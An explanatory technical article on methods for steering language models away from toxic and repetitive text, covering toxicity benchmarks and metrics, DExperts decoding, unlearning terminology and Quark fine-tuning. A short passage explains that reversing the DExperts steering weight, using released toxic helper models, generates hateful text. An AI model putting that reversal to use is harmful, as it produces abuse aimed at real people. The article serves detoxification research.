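# Steering language models away from unwanted text with unlearning objectives and expert and anti-expert decoding

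## Unwanted text and how its removal is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and people use it to answer questions, hold conversations or draft documents. Along with grammar and facts, the model picks up unwanted behaviors. It may insult people, repeat a sentence endlessly, use the wrong tone or put the same word in every answer. Some of these behaviors come from the training text, and others from a later stage in which developers reward certain outputs and accidentally reward unwanted behavior.

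Researchers have tried two main ways to reduce unwanted text from trained models. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). *Decoding-time methods* leave the weights alone and change how the program picks each next word. Most published experiments concern *detoxification*, which means making a model write rude, hateful or abusive text less often. This is partly because researchers in that area share a set of prompts and an automatic grader.

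### How a language model writes

A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v,

P(v | text so far) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over all tokens w.

Suppose only three tokens were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting 2 from the first logit changes the probabilities to about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so a modest change to one logit can make the most likely token much less likely. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

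A program that always takes the most probable token tends to get stuck repeating itself. One that draws from the whole vocabulary tends to produce nonsense, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together have enough probability to come up often. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed *nucleus sampling* to avoid both problems. The program keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws from the set. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens of the example (0.67 and 0.24) already reach the threshold, so the program discards the third. The set may contain only a few tokens when the next word is nearly certain, and hundreds when many words would fit.

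### Why harmless prompts lead to insults and loops

Training on web text pushes a model to give high probability to whatever token came next in the text, whether or not the writing is worth imitating. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a toxicity classifier over the training corpus of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and over an open replica of that corpus. The classifier flagged 4.3% of the documents in OpenAI's corpus and 2.1% in the replica. OpenAI had already excluded links from a list of offensive forums.

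These small shares have a large effect. When Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 harmless prompts and let it continue each one 25 times, 48% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. For the far larger GPT-3, the figure was 50%. Even CTRL, a model that takes a control code for the kind of text to write, reached 44% with the code set to Wikipedia. The way people write may be part of the reason. In the web sentences the researchers collected, offensive language usually appeared in only one half of the sentence, so a harmless first half was weak evidence that the second half would be harmless. Many of the harmless prompts that led every tested model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

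Repetition has a different, self-reinforcing mechanism. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. When GPT-2 Large always chose the most probable token, 73.66% of its passages ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of human passages. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 reduced the model's rate to 0.36%.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced much of the repetition in generated text to the training data. They sorted training texts by how often word pairs recur in them and trained separate GPT-2 models on the more and the less repetitive portions. The models' repetition rose with that of their training text and was more than ten times as high. Increasing model size reduced repetition only up to a point. Fine-tuning reduced it when the examples were unrepetitive: the share of repeated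 word pairs in text from Meta's Llama 2 fell from 47.79% to 15.08% after training on one set of instructions and answers, but rose to 54.10% after training on another, more repetitive set. Decoding still matters because the top-token rule exposes a tendency learned from the data.

### Where one can intervene

Developers who want less of some kind of text can act at six places:

- In the training data, they can remove or replace offensive documents before training starts.
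- With examples, they can fine-tune the finished model on text of the kind they want.
- With a reward, they can have the model write samples, grade each sample with a number, and fine-tune so that high-graded text becomes more probable.
- With preference pairs, they can fine-tune on two continuations of the same prompt so that the better one gains probability over the worse.
- At each token, they can alter the logits before the draw and leave the weights as they are.
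- In the prompt, they can simply tell the model what not to write.

Removing toxic documents from the training data can reduce toxicity, but it may also make a model harder to steer away from toxic text later. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) includes two such filters among its baselines. One drops documents that contain a listed bad word, and the other drops documents that a classifier scores above 0.25 for toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) instead mixed varying amounts of text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, into the training data. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, but after steering they were less toxic than models trained on cleaner data. The proposed explanation is that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it.

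Prompting is easy, but its effect can be weak. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on about 1,200 toxic prompts. An instruction that forbade toxic content lowered the models' average toxicity score from 17.72% to 13.46%. Versions of such models that had been further fine-tuned on worked reasoning examples, unrelated to toxicity, scored 41.93% with a neutral instruction and 40.89% with the prohibition. The fine-tuning had apparently made the models much more toxic and the instruction nearly useless. Developers could easily miss this, because none of the eight model reports that Kini and colleagues reviewed, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, covered toxicity as a separate item.

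The crudest way to intervene at the token level is to ban a list of words. When Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every listed swearword and slur to zero, the share of harmless prompts that led GPT-2 to a toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%. Most of the toxicity evidently does not depend on the listed words.

### Two meanings of "unlearning"

Some of the fine-tuning methods go under the name of unlearning, and the word causes confusion because it has two uses.

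The older use of "unlearning" concerns deletion. European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and engineers began to ask how to honour such a request once a model has trained on the data (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). By the exact standard, unlearning succeeds if the altered model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) pursues a looser version of this aim, making a model forget particular passages of text to protect privacy. *Knowledge unlearning* here means making a model act as if it had never trained on certain facts or documents.

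The newer use of "unlearning" concerns behaviour. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced *reinforced unlearning*, which fine-tunes GPT-2 on graded samples of its own output until text with toxicity, repetition or unwanted sentiment becomes rarer. This method has no set F, because nobody can list the documents that led the model to produce such text, and no retrained model to compare with.

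Neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data. The new model might still draw something very like him, because it generalises from the remaining data. A filter that blocks all pictures of Spiderman, meanwhile, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, accordingly sort the field by whether methods are intended to remove or suppress.

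Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, go further and want to reserve the word "unlearning" for deletion. Their best argument is that a model can score perfectly on a test of non-disclosure by refusing every question about a deleted book, whereas a model retrained without the book would often make a reasonable guess. Insults are simpler to measure, because a lower rate is better as long as the text stays good. The objection to the name still seems sound. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which paraphrased questions or a little extra fine-tuning brought back supposedly forgotten content, and a reader who takes "unlearned toxicity" to mean that the model can no longer produce insults would expect too much.

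### The shared toxicity test

Gehman and colleagues built their prompts from sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They took 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Of the roughly 100,000 prompts, about 77,000 are non-toxic by themselves. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) drew 10,000 of these at random for *DExperts*, and Lu and colleagues reused them. For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, usually by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

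The grader is the Perspective API, an online Google service that scores text from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of a discussion. The API's classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Its score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and a separate score covers severity. Google has changed the hosted version over time, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

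Gehman and colleagues checked the grader against their own judgement and agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents and 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2, so it was less reliable on the kind of text it grades in the test. It also tends to rate harmless mentions of minority groups as toxic.

Two numbers summarise the scores. *Average maximum toxicity* is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

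| Prompt | Worst score among 25 | Continuations at 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 10 |

Average maximum toxicity is (0.20 + 0.55 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.55. Toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67, although only 11 of the 75 continuations (15%) are toxic. If a new method cut prompt C's toxic continuations from ten to one, and that one still scored 0.90, users would see far less toxic text, but both metrics would stay the same. If the method instead lowered prompt B's worst score from 0.55 to 0.49, toxicity probability would halve even though the text would hardly change.

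The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a model's single answer is toxic. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, had the smallest GPT-2 write one continuation for each non-toxic prompt, and about 4.2% scored above 0.5. If every prompt had the same risk, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − 0.958²⁵, or about 66%. Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for the same model. The samples differ, but one would expect a gap in this direction if some prompts are much more likely than others to produce toxic text.

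A model could score zero for toxicity by writing nothing but full stops, so researchers also measure the quality of the text. *Perplexity* is how surprising a text is to a reference model, here usually GPT-2 XL. For a continuation of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(token t | everything before it) ).

A perplexity of 12 means that the reference model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Researchers read lower values as more fluent, but repetitive text can also score low. In the experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while the looping text from the top-token rule had 1.50. Perplexity also does not measure whether a continuation is true or relevant to the prompt. Values are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way. Liu and colleagues give 25.45 for untreated GPT-2 Large, while Lu and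 colleagues give 11.31, both with GPT-2 XL as the reference.

*Distinct n-grams* (Dist-1, Dist-2, Dist-3) measure variety. The score is the number of different n-grams, or runs of n words, among the 25 continuations of a prompt, divided by the total number of words. If the only continuations were "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", they would contain six words, with four different words and three different pairs, so Dist-1 would be 0.67 and Dist-2 would be 0.5. Repetition lowers the score, but random words raise it. Because each prompt is scored separately, a model could also score well by giving the same 25 varied replies to every prompt.

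On the 10,000 harmless prompts, untreated GPT-2 Large has an average maximum toxicity of 0.527, a toxicity probability of 0.520 and a Dist-2 of 0.85. Besides using these measures, Liu and colleagues had people compare 960 pairs of continuations from different methods. They asked three raters per pair which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent and which followed more sensibly from the prompt.

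## DExperts: subtracting a toxic model's preferences at each token

DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", reduces toxic text without changing the base model's weights. Liu and colleagues published the method in 2021 and tested it mainly on GPT-2. It runs two helper models alongside the base model, an *anti-expert* further trained on toxic comments and an *expert* further trained on harmless ones. For each possible next token, the method raises the base model's score if the expert scores that token higher than the anti-expert does, and lowers it if the expert scores it lower.

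### Training the two helpers

Both helper models are copies of GPT-2 that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on online comments from a public competition run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Human annotators had judged the toxicity of each comment. A comment went into the toxic set if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, and into the non-toxic set only if none did. The rest went into neither set. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones.

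The researchers trained the pair in three sizes, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters (weights). On one graphics processor, training the toxic helper took between 18 minutes and an hour and a half, depending on its size. Training the non-toxic helper took between about 3 and 15 hours because it used far more comments.

The base model already writes mostly harmless text, but DExperts still trains an expert because online comments differ from other web text in more than their insults. For instance, they are short and informal, and often address another commenter. Subtracting only the anti-expert's scores from the base model's would penalise all of these features. When the expert and anti-expert have both learned from comments, the features they share largely cancel out, and the remaining difference has more to do with toxicity.

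### How the correction works

At each step all three models read the text so far and compute a logit for every token. They need the same vocabulary, because the method combines their scores token by token. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep only the base model's most probable tokens, by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and give every other token a probability of zero.
2. For each remaining token, subtract the anti-expert's logit from the expert's, multiply the difference by the steering strength alpha, and add the result to the base model's logit.
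3. Apply the softmax function to the new logits and draw one token as usual.

If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

softmax( z + alpha · (z⁺ − z⁻) ).

One can write the same rule with probabilities in place of logits. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant, and within one model that constant is the same for every token. Adding logits therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities, and subtracting them to dividing. The constants disappear when the softmax makes everything sum to one. For each token v that survived the first step,

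new P(v) ∝ P(v) · ( P⁺(v) / P⁻(v) )^alpha,

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the helpers give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the token keeps its original weight. If the expert finds it twice as likely as the anti-expert does, its weight doubles at alpha = 1 and quadruples at alpha = 2. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses the same expression with different helpers for knowledge unlearning, and other researchers have steered much larger models in this way.

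Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The word "her" would point towards an assault, while "his" could lead to his coat. Suppose that three candidates are left after the first step, with these made-up probabilities:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert / anti-expert | Result, alpha = 1 | Result, alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
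| his | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| her | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

With alpha = 2, the weights are 0.40 × 2² = 1.60, 0.50 × 0.5² = 0.125 and 0.10 × 1² = 0.10. Dividing each by their total, 1.825, gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. With alpha = 1, the weights are 0.80, 0.25 and 0.10, and dividing each by their total, 1.15, gives about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.09.

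The base model writes "her" half the time, but at alpha = 2 this falls to about one time in fifteen. A list of banned words would not include "her", but the helpers can make it less likely here because the probabilities they assign depend on context. The word "the" also becomes less likely, even though both helpers give it the same probability, because its weight stays the same while the total weight of all the words grows.

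### Why the candidates are cut first

Without the first step, the formula could give high scores to absurd words. The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous, and training does little to make either helper model's probabilities precise for nonsensical words.

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which subtracts a weak model's scores from a strong model's to improve text in general, contains a good example. In a context where the token "NetMessage" made no sense, the strong model gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the weak model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio is about 37,500, much higher than for sensible candidates such as "Hawaii". If the strong model served as both base model and expert, the weak model served as anti-expert, and alpha were 2, the weight of "NetMessage" would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ × 37,500², or about 4.2. A sensible token with a probability of 0.40 and a ratio of 1 would have a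 weight of 0.40, so "NetMessage" would be about ten times as likely. Cutting the candidate list after this reweighting would not remove it, because it would already rank first.

Filtering the base model's tokens first also limits the expert and anti-expert, because they can only reweight tokens that are already likely under the base model. If only one token is left, as may happen in the middle of a stock phrase, the correction has no effect. If all the remaining tokens lead to an insult, the model will still produce one of them.

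### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

The main test used GPT-2 Large as the base model, the 10,000 harmless prompts described above, and alpha = 2. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the least toxic 2% of a large collection of web pages, as an example of ordinary fine-tuning on clean text.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
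| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning on clean web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, medium helpers | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.82 |

DExperts with large helper models cut the toxicity probability, the chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, by three quarters. Its perplexity was only slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's, and the fine-tuned model was almost three times as likely to produce a toxic continuation. GeDi, the best earlier decoding-time method in the comparison, had a toxicity probability of 0.217 and a perplexity of 60.03.

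The smallest helpers reduced toxicity slightly more than the largest, but the text was less fluent. It is still encouraging that a helper with 124 million parameters could steer a base model six times its size. When Liu and colleagues raised alpha from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 prompts, toxicity also fell and perplexity rose smoothly, so a developer can choose a compromise between toxicity and fluency without retraining anything.

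The automatic scores may be unreliable because Jigsaw supplied the comments that trained the helpers and also runs the Perspective API, which graded the results. The helpers and the grader may make some of the same mistakes, so the human ratings are valuable. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than untreated GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. They also rated it less toxic more often than each competing method.

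A gap of only 10% is compatible with the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 because the raters compared single continuations and could call a tie. Most single continuations are harmless with or without steering, so the raters had little reason to prefer one.

Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 that they could access only through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so they corrected those probabilities and sampled from those tokens. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. The method evidently works without the base model's weights or its full list of probabilities.

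The experiment is weaker evidence that small helpers can steer a much larger model, because it steered Ada, the smallest model that OpenAI then offered under the GPT-3 name. OpenAI had not published Ada's size, but EleutherAI, a research group, compared its test scores with those in the GPT-3 paper and found that they matched those of a model with about 350 million parameters. If Ada was that size, each of the 774-million-parameter helpers was more than twice as large as the model it steered.

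Another experiment varied the amount of training data. With only 40,960 tokens for each helper, or about 650 comments on the toxic side, DExperts reduced average maximum toxicity to roughly GeDi's level after about three minutes of training. More data reduced it further. Because a few hundred examples are enough for a large effect, people whose idea of unwanted text differs from Jigsaw's could train an anti-expert on their own data. For example, a community that uses a reclaimed slur among its members could collect examples of what it considers abuse.

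All these scores depend on the model and grader used at the time. GPT-2 only continues text, whereas most people now use models that have had extensive further training to follow instructions. Google has also changed the grader, its Perspective API. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, with a newer version of the API, and the toxicity ranking changed. The comparisons within the table still hold for the 2021 grader, but comparing the 0.128 with a score from a later version can't show which method is better.

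### Running costs and two later tests

DExperts needs little training, but it adds to the cost of every token because three models have to run instead of one. An appendix to the 2021 paper gives the time for a continuation of up to 20 tokens on a single graphics processor:

| Method | Seconds per continuation | Relative to GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated or fine-tuned | 0.094 | 1.0 |
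| DExperts, small helpers | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium helpers | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.334 | 3.6 |

DExperts was fast compared with PPLM, an older decoding-time method that adjusts the model's internal state at each step and took 25.39 seconds. Fine-tuning is better suited to heavy use, though, because a fine-tuned model runs at its original speed after training.

Surana and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown in their 2026 replication, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds, using the smallest GPT-2 as the base model and two helpers of the same size. Three equal models should take roughly three times as long as one, and the 2021 figure for three large models was 3.6 times. Much of the tenfold increase therefore probably comes from the way they ran the models. On a second set of prompts, the time rose to 3.2 seconds. They attribute this to the method doing more work on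 difficult prompts, but the formula needs the same computation for every token, however difficult the prompt. A simpler explanation is that they allowed 30 tokens instead of 20, which alone would raise the time to about 3 seconds.

The same replication found that steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.0%. This agrees with the direction of the original result but does not show that steering removes all toxic output. In the 2021 test, 12.8% of prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, so at least 0.5% of all continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues drew one continuation per prompt from a subset of the prompts, and a rate that low is easy to miss in a small sample. At alpha = 2 the text was repetitive, so they had to lower alpha to 1.5 and add a penalty for repeated tokens. This problem may not show up in perplexity, since repetitive text often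 scores well.

A second re-test seems at first to contradict the 2021 paper. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) tested twelve control methods under the same conditions. One task was to generate text with a positive or negative tone from prompts that GPT-2 continues in either tone about equally often. DExperts produced the requested tone 50.53% of the time, compared with 95.4% in the original experiments.

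The likely cause is the setting of alpha, which the appendix to the re-test lists as 0.0 for DExperts. At that value the formula multiplies the helpers' scores by zero and leaves the base model unchanged, which would be right about half the time by chance. If Lorandi and Belz actually used that value, their score is no evidence against DExperts. Their memory figures are still informative, because all three models have to be loaded whatever the value of alpha. GPT-2 Large needs about 3.2 gigabytes by itself and about 9.2 gigabytes with two large helpers.

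### Steering away without steering towards

Collecting examples of unwanted text is often easier than saying what should replace it. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version with no separate expert, in which the base model takes the expert's place. Putting z for z⁺ in the formula gives

softmax( (1 + alpha) · z − alpha · z⁻ ).

*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a formula of this form and notes that it matches DExperts. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still describes DExperts among its background methods.

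In terms of probabilities, a token's weight is now P(v)^(1 + alpha) / P⁻(v)^alpha. With alpha = 2, the method cubes the base model's probabilities before dividing. In the earlier example, the results for "his", "her" and "the" become about 0.66, 0.32 and 0.01. The unwanted "her" is still fairly likely, while the harmless "the" has almost disappeared because the base model gave it a low probability. Cubing widens every gap between likely and unlikely tokens, including gaps unrelated to toxicity.

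This version's toxicity probability was 0.191, worse than the full method's 0.128 but well below the 0.360 from fine-tuning on clean text. The quality of the writing suffered more, with perplexity rising to 52.02 and Dist-3 falling from 0.85 to 0.73. The cubing may explain the loss of variety but not the higher perplexity, since a preference for likely tokens should lower perplexity. Liu and colleagues suspect that the base model and the anti-expert contrast less effectively, which is consistent with the reason for training both helpers on comments.

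Leaving out the expert mattered far more when the goal was to change the text's tone. For this experiment, the researchers trained one helper model on about 5,000 positive passages from film reviews and another on a similar number of negative ones. They then selected 2,500 prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2 Large's continuations had been negative, and tried to make the continuations positive.

| Method | Toxicity probability (lower is better) | Negative prompts continued positively (higher is better) |
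|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.00% |
| Expert writing alone | 0.464 | 43.80% |
| Base model with anti-expert only | 0.191 | 4.43% |
| Base model with both helpers | 0.128 | 36.42% |

Subtracting negativity alone produced positive text only 4.43% of the time, compared with 36.42% for the full method. The comparison is not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues used alpha = 2.0 for the anti-expert-only version and 3.2 for the full one. A higher alpha might have narrowed the gap, but the gap is large. Subtracting positivity alone also had little effect. On prompts that led GPT-2 to positive text 99.08% of the time, it lowered the share only to 93.75%, while the full method lowered it to 35.99%.

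Almost any continuation that is not abusive passes the toxicity test, and the base model usually has plenty of those among its candidates. When the anti-expert makes abusive tokens less likely, the probability goes to tokens that are mostly acceptable. The sentiment task requires a cheerful continuation, but after a gloomy prompt, most of the candidates are gloomy. Subtraction makes the gloomiest less likely and shifts probability to others that are nearly as gloomy. An anti-expert contains no information about what a cheerful continuation would look like.

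This suggests that subtraction alone can work when the base model's other candidate tokens are mostly fine, as they probably are when the unwanted text is a swearword or a verbal tic. When the whole context leads the model towards unwanted text, a developer would also need examples of wanted text.

Using an expert without a base model also has drawbacks. The positive expert turned more negative prompts positive than the full method did, but its perplexity was higher, at 64.32 against 45.83, because it tended to make every text more like a film review. The non-toxic expert alone was hardly better than untreated GPT-2 at avoiding toxicity. It learned from harmless comments how people comment politely, but this apparently did little to make abuse unlikely in other kinds of text.

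The scores for tone probably overstate the method's effect somewhat. The classifier that graded the text was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the expert and anti-expert, so a text could score well by sounding like a favourable review. But human raters did confirm the effect. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, they preferred DExperts over unmodified GPT-2 and three of the four other methods in 62% to 78% of comparisons. GeDi came close on tone, but its text was less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

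Changing a text's tone can also change what it claims. In a small trial, Liu and colleagues used the helpers to steer a model that rewrites sentences. The model changed a sentence describing oat milk as tasty and good for the environment to "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment." The helpers had learned which words go with a negative review, and the formula includes no check on whether those words are true.

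### The same formula in reverse

A negative alpha swaps the roles of the two helpers. In the example with "his" and "her", alpha = −2 would raise the probability of "her" from 0.50 to about 0.91. The experiments on tone relied on this symmetry. GPT-2 Large continued neutral prompts positively 94.46% of the time with alpha at 3.2 and 3.77% of the time with alpha at −3.2.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the method to generate hateful or extremist text automatically. Training a working helper takes only a few hundred comments and a few minutes. The researchers also released their own trained helpers, including the toxic one, which Surana and colleagues later downloaded for their replication.

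Anyone with a toxic helper can produce toxic text by running it directly, but DExperts also lets them combine its toxic tendencies with the fluency of a better model. The GPT-3 experiment showed that DExperts can steer a model available only through a company's interface, provided the interface returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A company can make this misuse harder by withholding those probabilities, but then outside developers couldn't use DExperts to reduce toxicity either.

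## Quark: training a model on its own graded output

Fine-tuning avoids the extra computation DExperts needs when generating text. But ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of example text, and good examples of "not insulting" or "not repetitive" are hard to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to train on the unwanted text itself.

### Penalising listed tokens

The most direct way is to lower the probability of particular tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, list some tokens that would be wrong at a given step and add a cost that grows with their probability. If C is the list, the cost is

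unlikelihood loss = − Σ log(1 − P(c | text so far)), where the sum runs over the tokens c in C.

A listed token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds only 0.01. The training therefore acts mainly on bad tokens that the model is likely to write. The full loss keeps the ordinary term, −log P(correct next token), so the model still learns from the text as usual.

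Welleck and colleagues used the method against repetition. Their list contained every token already in the text, except the correct next one. This helps, but it only corrects the model on human-written text, and loops arise when a model continues its own writing. They therefore added a stage in which the model wrote 100-token continuations and the loss penalised each token in a repeated phrase.

The experiments used a model trained on Wikipedia articles that generated text by always choosing the most probable token. Before either stage, 44.2% of the four-word runs in its continuations were duplicates. After both stages, 5.8% were, compared with 0.6% in human text. The model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose only from 25.64 to 26.72. The second stage alone reduced GPT-2's duplicates from 50.6% to 4.2% in only 1,500 training updates.

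Repetition suits this method because a program can find a repeated phrase and mark its exact tokens. Insults are harder to mark. No single word in "he grabbed her" is offensive, and a toxicity classifier gives one score to the whole text, which doesn't show which token belongs on the list. Gehman and colleagues' word ban had only a small effect, which suggests that listing swearwords would leave most of the problem in place.

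### One round of Quark

Quark, short for "Quantized Reward Konditioning", needs only a grade for each whole text. Lu and colleagues add K new tokens to the model's vocabulary, r1 to rK, which serve as labels for how good a text is. The method then works as follows:

1. Have the model continue a large set of prompts.
2. Give each continuation a reward, such as one minus its toxicity score.
3. Sort all the texts collected so far by reward and divide them into K groups of equal size (quantiles).
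4. Put the group's reward token in front of each text, with r1 for the worst group and rK for the best.
5. Fine-tune the model on texts from all the groups.
6. Put rK in front of the prompts, have the model write new continuations, add them to the collection and return to step 2.

After training, the developer puts rK in front of every prompt.

Suppose that K is 5 and that the model has continued "My neighbour is" in five ways, with these made-up rewards:

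| Continuation | Reward | Label in round 1 | Label in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a retired nurse | 0.98 | r5 | r5 |
| always late with the rent | 0.90 | r4 | r3 |
| a bit of a pain | 0.65 | r3 | r2 |
| a stupid old fool | 0.15 | r2 | r1 |
| a worthless idiot | 0.05 | r1 | r1 |

In round 1 the model trains on all five texts, including "r1 My neighbour is a worthless idiot". It learns to write insults after r1 and harmless text after r5. Suppose it then writes five new continuations after r5, with rewards of 0.99, 0.96, 0.93, 0.70 and 0.30. The collection now has ten texts, so each label covers two. The remark about the rent keeps its reward but falls from the second-best group to the middle one because texts with higher rewards have been added. The standard for r5 therefore rises as the model improves.

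For a prompt x and a continuation y from group k, training maximises the average of

log P(y | rk, x) − beta · Σ KL(t), with KL(t) = Σ P₀(v) · log( P₀(v) / P(v) ).

The first term is ordinary language-model training with a label in front. The second, the KL penalty, compares the original model's probability P₀(v) for every token v with the new model's P(v) at each position t in the text. In the three-token example from the start, lowering one logit by 2 changed the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, which gives a KL term of about 0.47. Lu and colleagues set beta to 0.05, so the penalty would be about 0.024. Because P₀ weights the sum, the penalty is greatest when the new model gives low probability to tokens that had high probability under the original model.

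For toxicity, Quark fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts, sorting its outputs into five groups by toxicity and repeating the sampling 16 times over 8,000 training updates. This took about 100 GPU hours, far more than training the helper models for DExperts.

### How PPO uses the same grades

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use to train language models on human feedback. PPO also samples texts and grades them, but it uses the size of each grade directly as a reward. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. The *advantage*, A, is the actual reward minus the expected reward. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

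Large steps can ruin the model, so PPO limits them. If q is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the sample, PPO maximises

min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" cuts q off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing.

Unlike PPO, Quark has no critic or clipping. It groups texts by the order of their rewards and ignores the size, so a grader whose scores are exaggerated but correctly ordered would produce the same groups. PPO makes low-reward texts less likely, whereas Quark trains the model to write them when given a low-reward token. Lu and colleagues point out that a developer can delete these tokens before releasing the model, which makes the toxic behaviour harder to trigger but doesn't rule it out.

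The two methods also calculate the KL penalty differently. PPO estimates it from the tokens the model sampled and subtracts it from the reward. Quark computes it over the whole vocabulary at every step, which may make training more stable.

### Results for toxicity and tone

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on the same 10,000 harmless web prompts as DExperts, and on creative writing prompts, which Quark had not trained on.

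| Method | Toxicity probability, web prompts | Perplexity, web prompts | Toxicity probability, story prompts | Perplexity, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | not comparable | 0.156 | not comparable |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

Quark reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 by 93% on web prompts and 97% on story prompts, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of writing. Dist-2, a measure of variety, fell slightly on web prompts, from 0.85 to 0.80. The table omits perplexities for DExperts because Liu and colleagues apparently calculated them differently.

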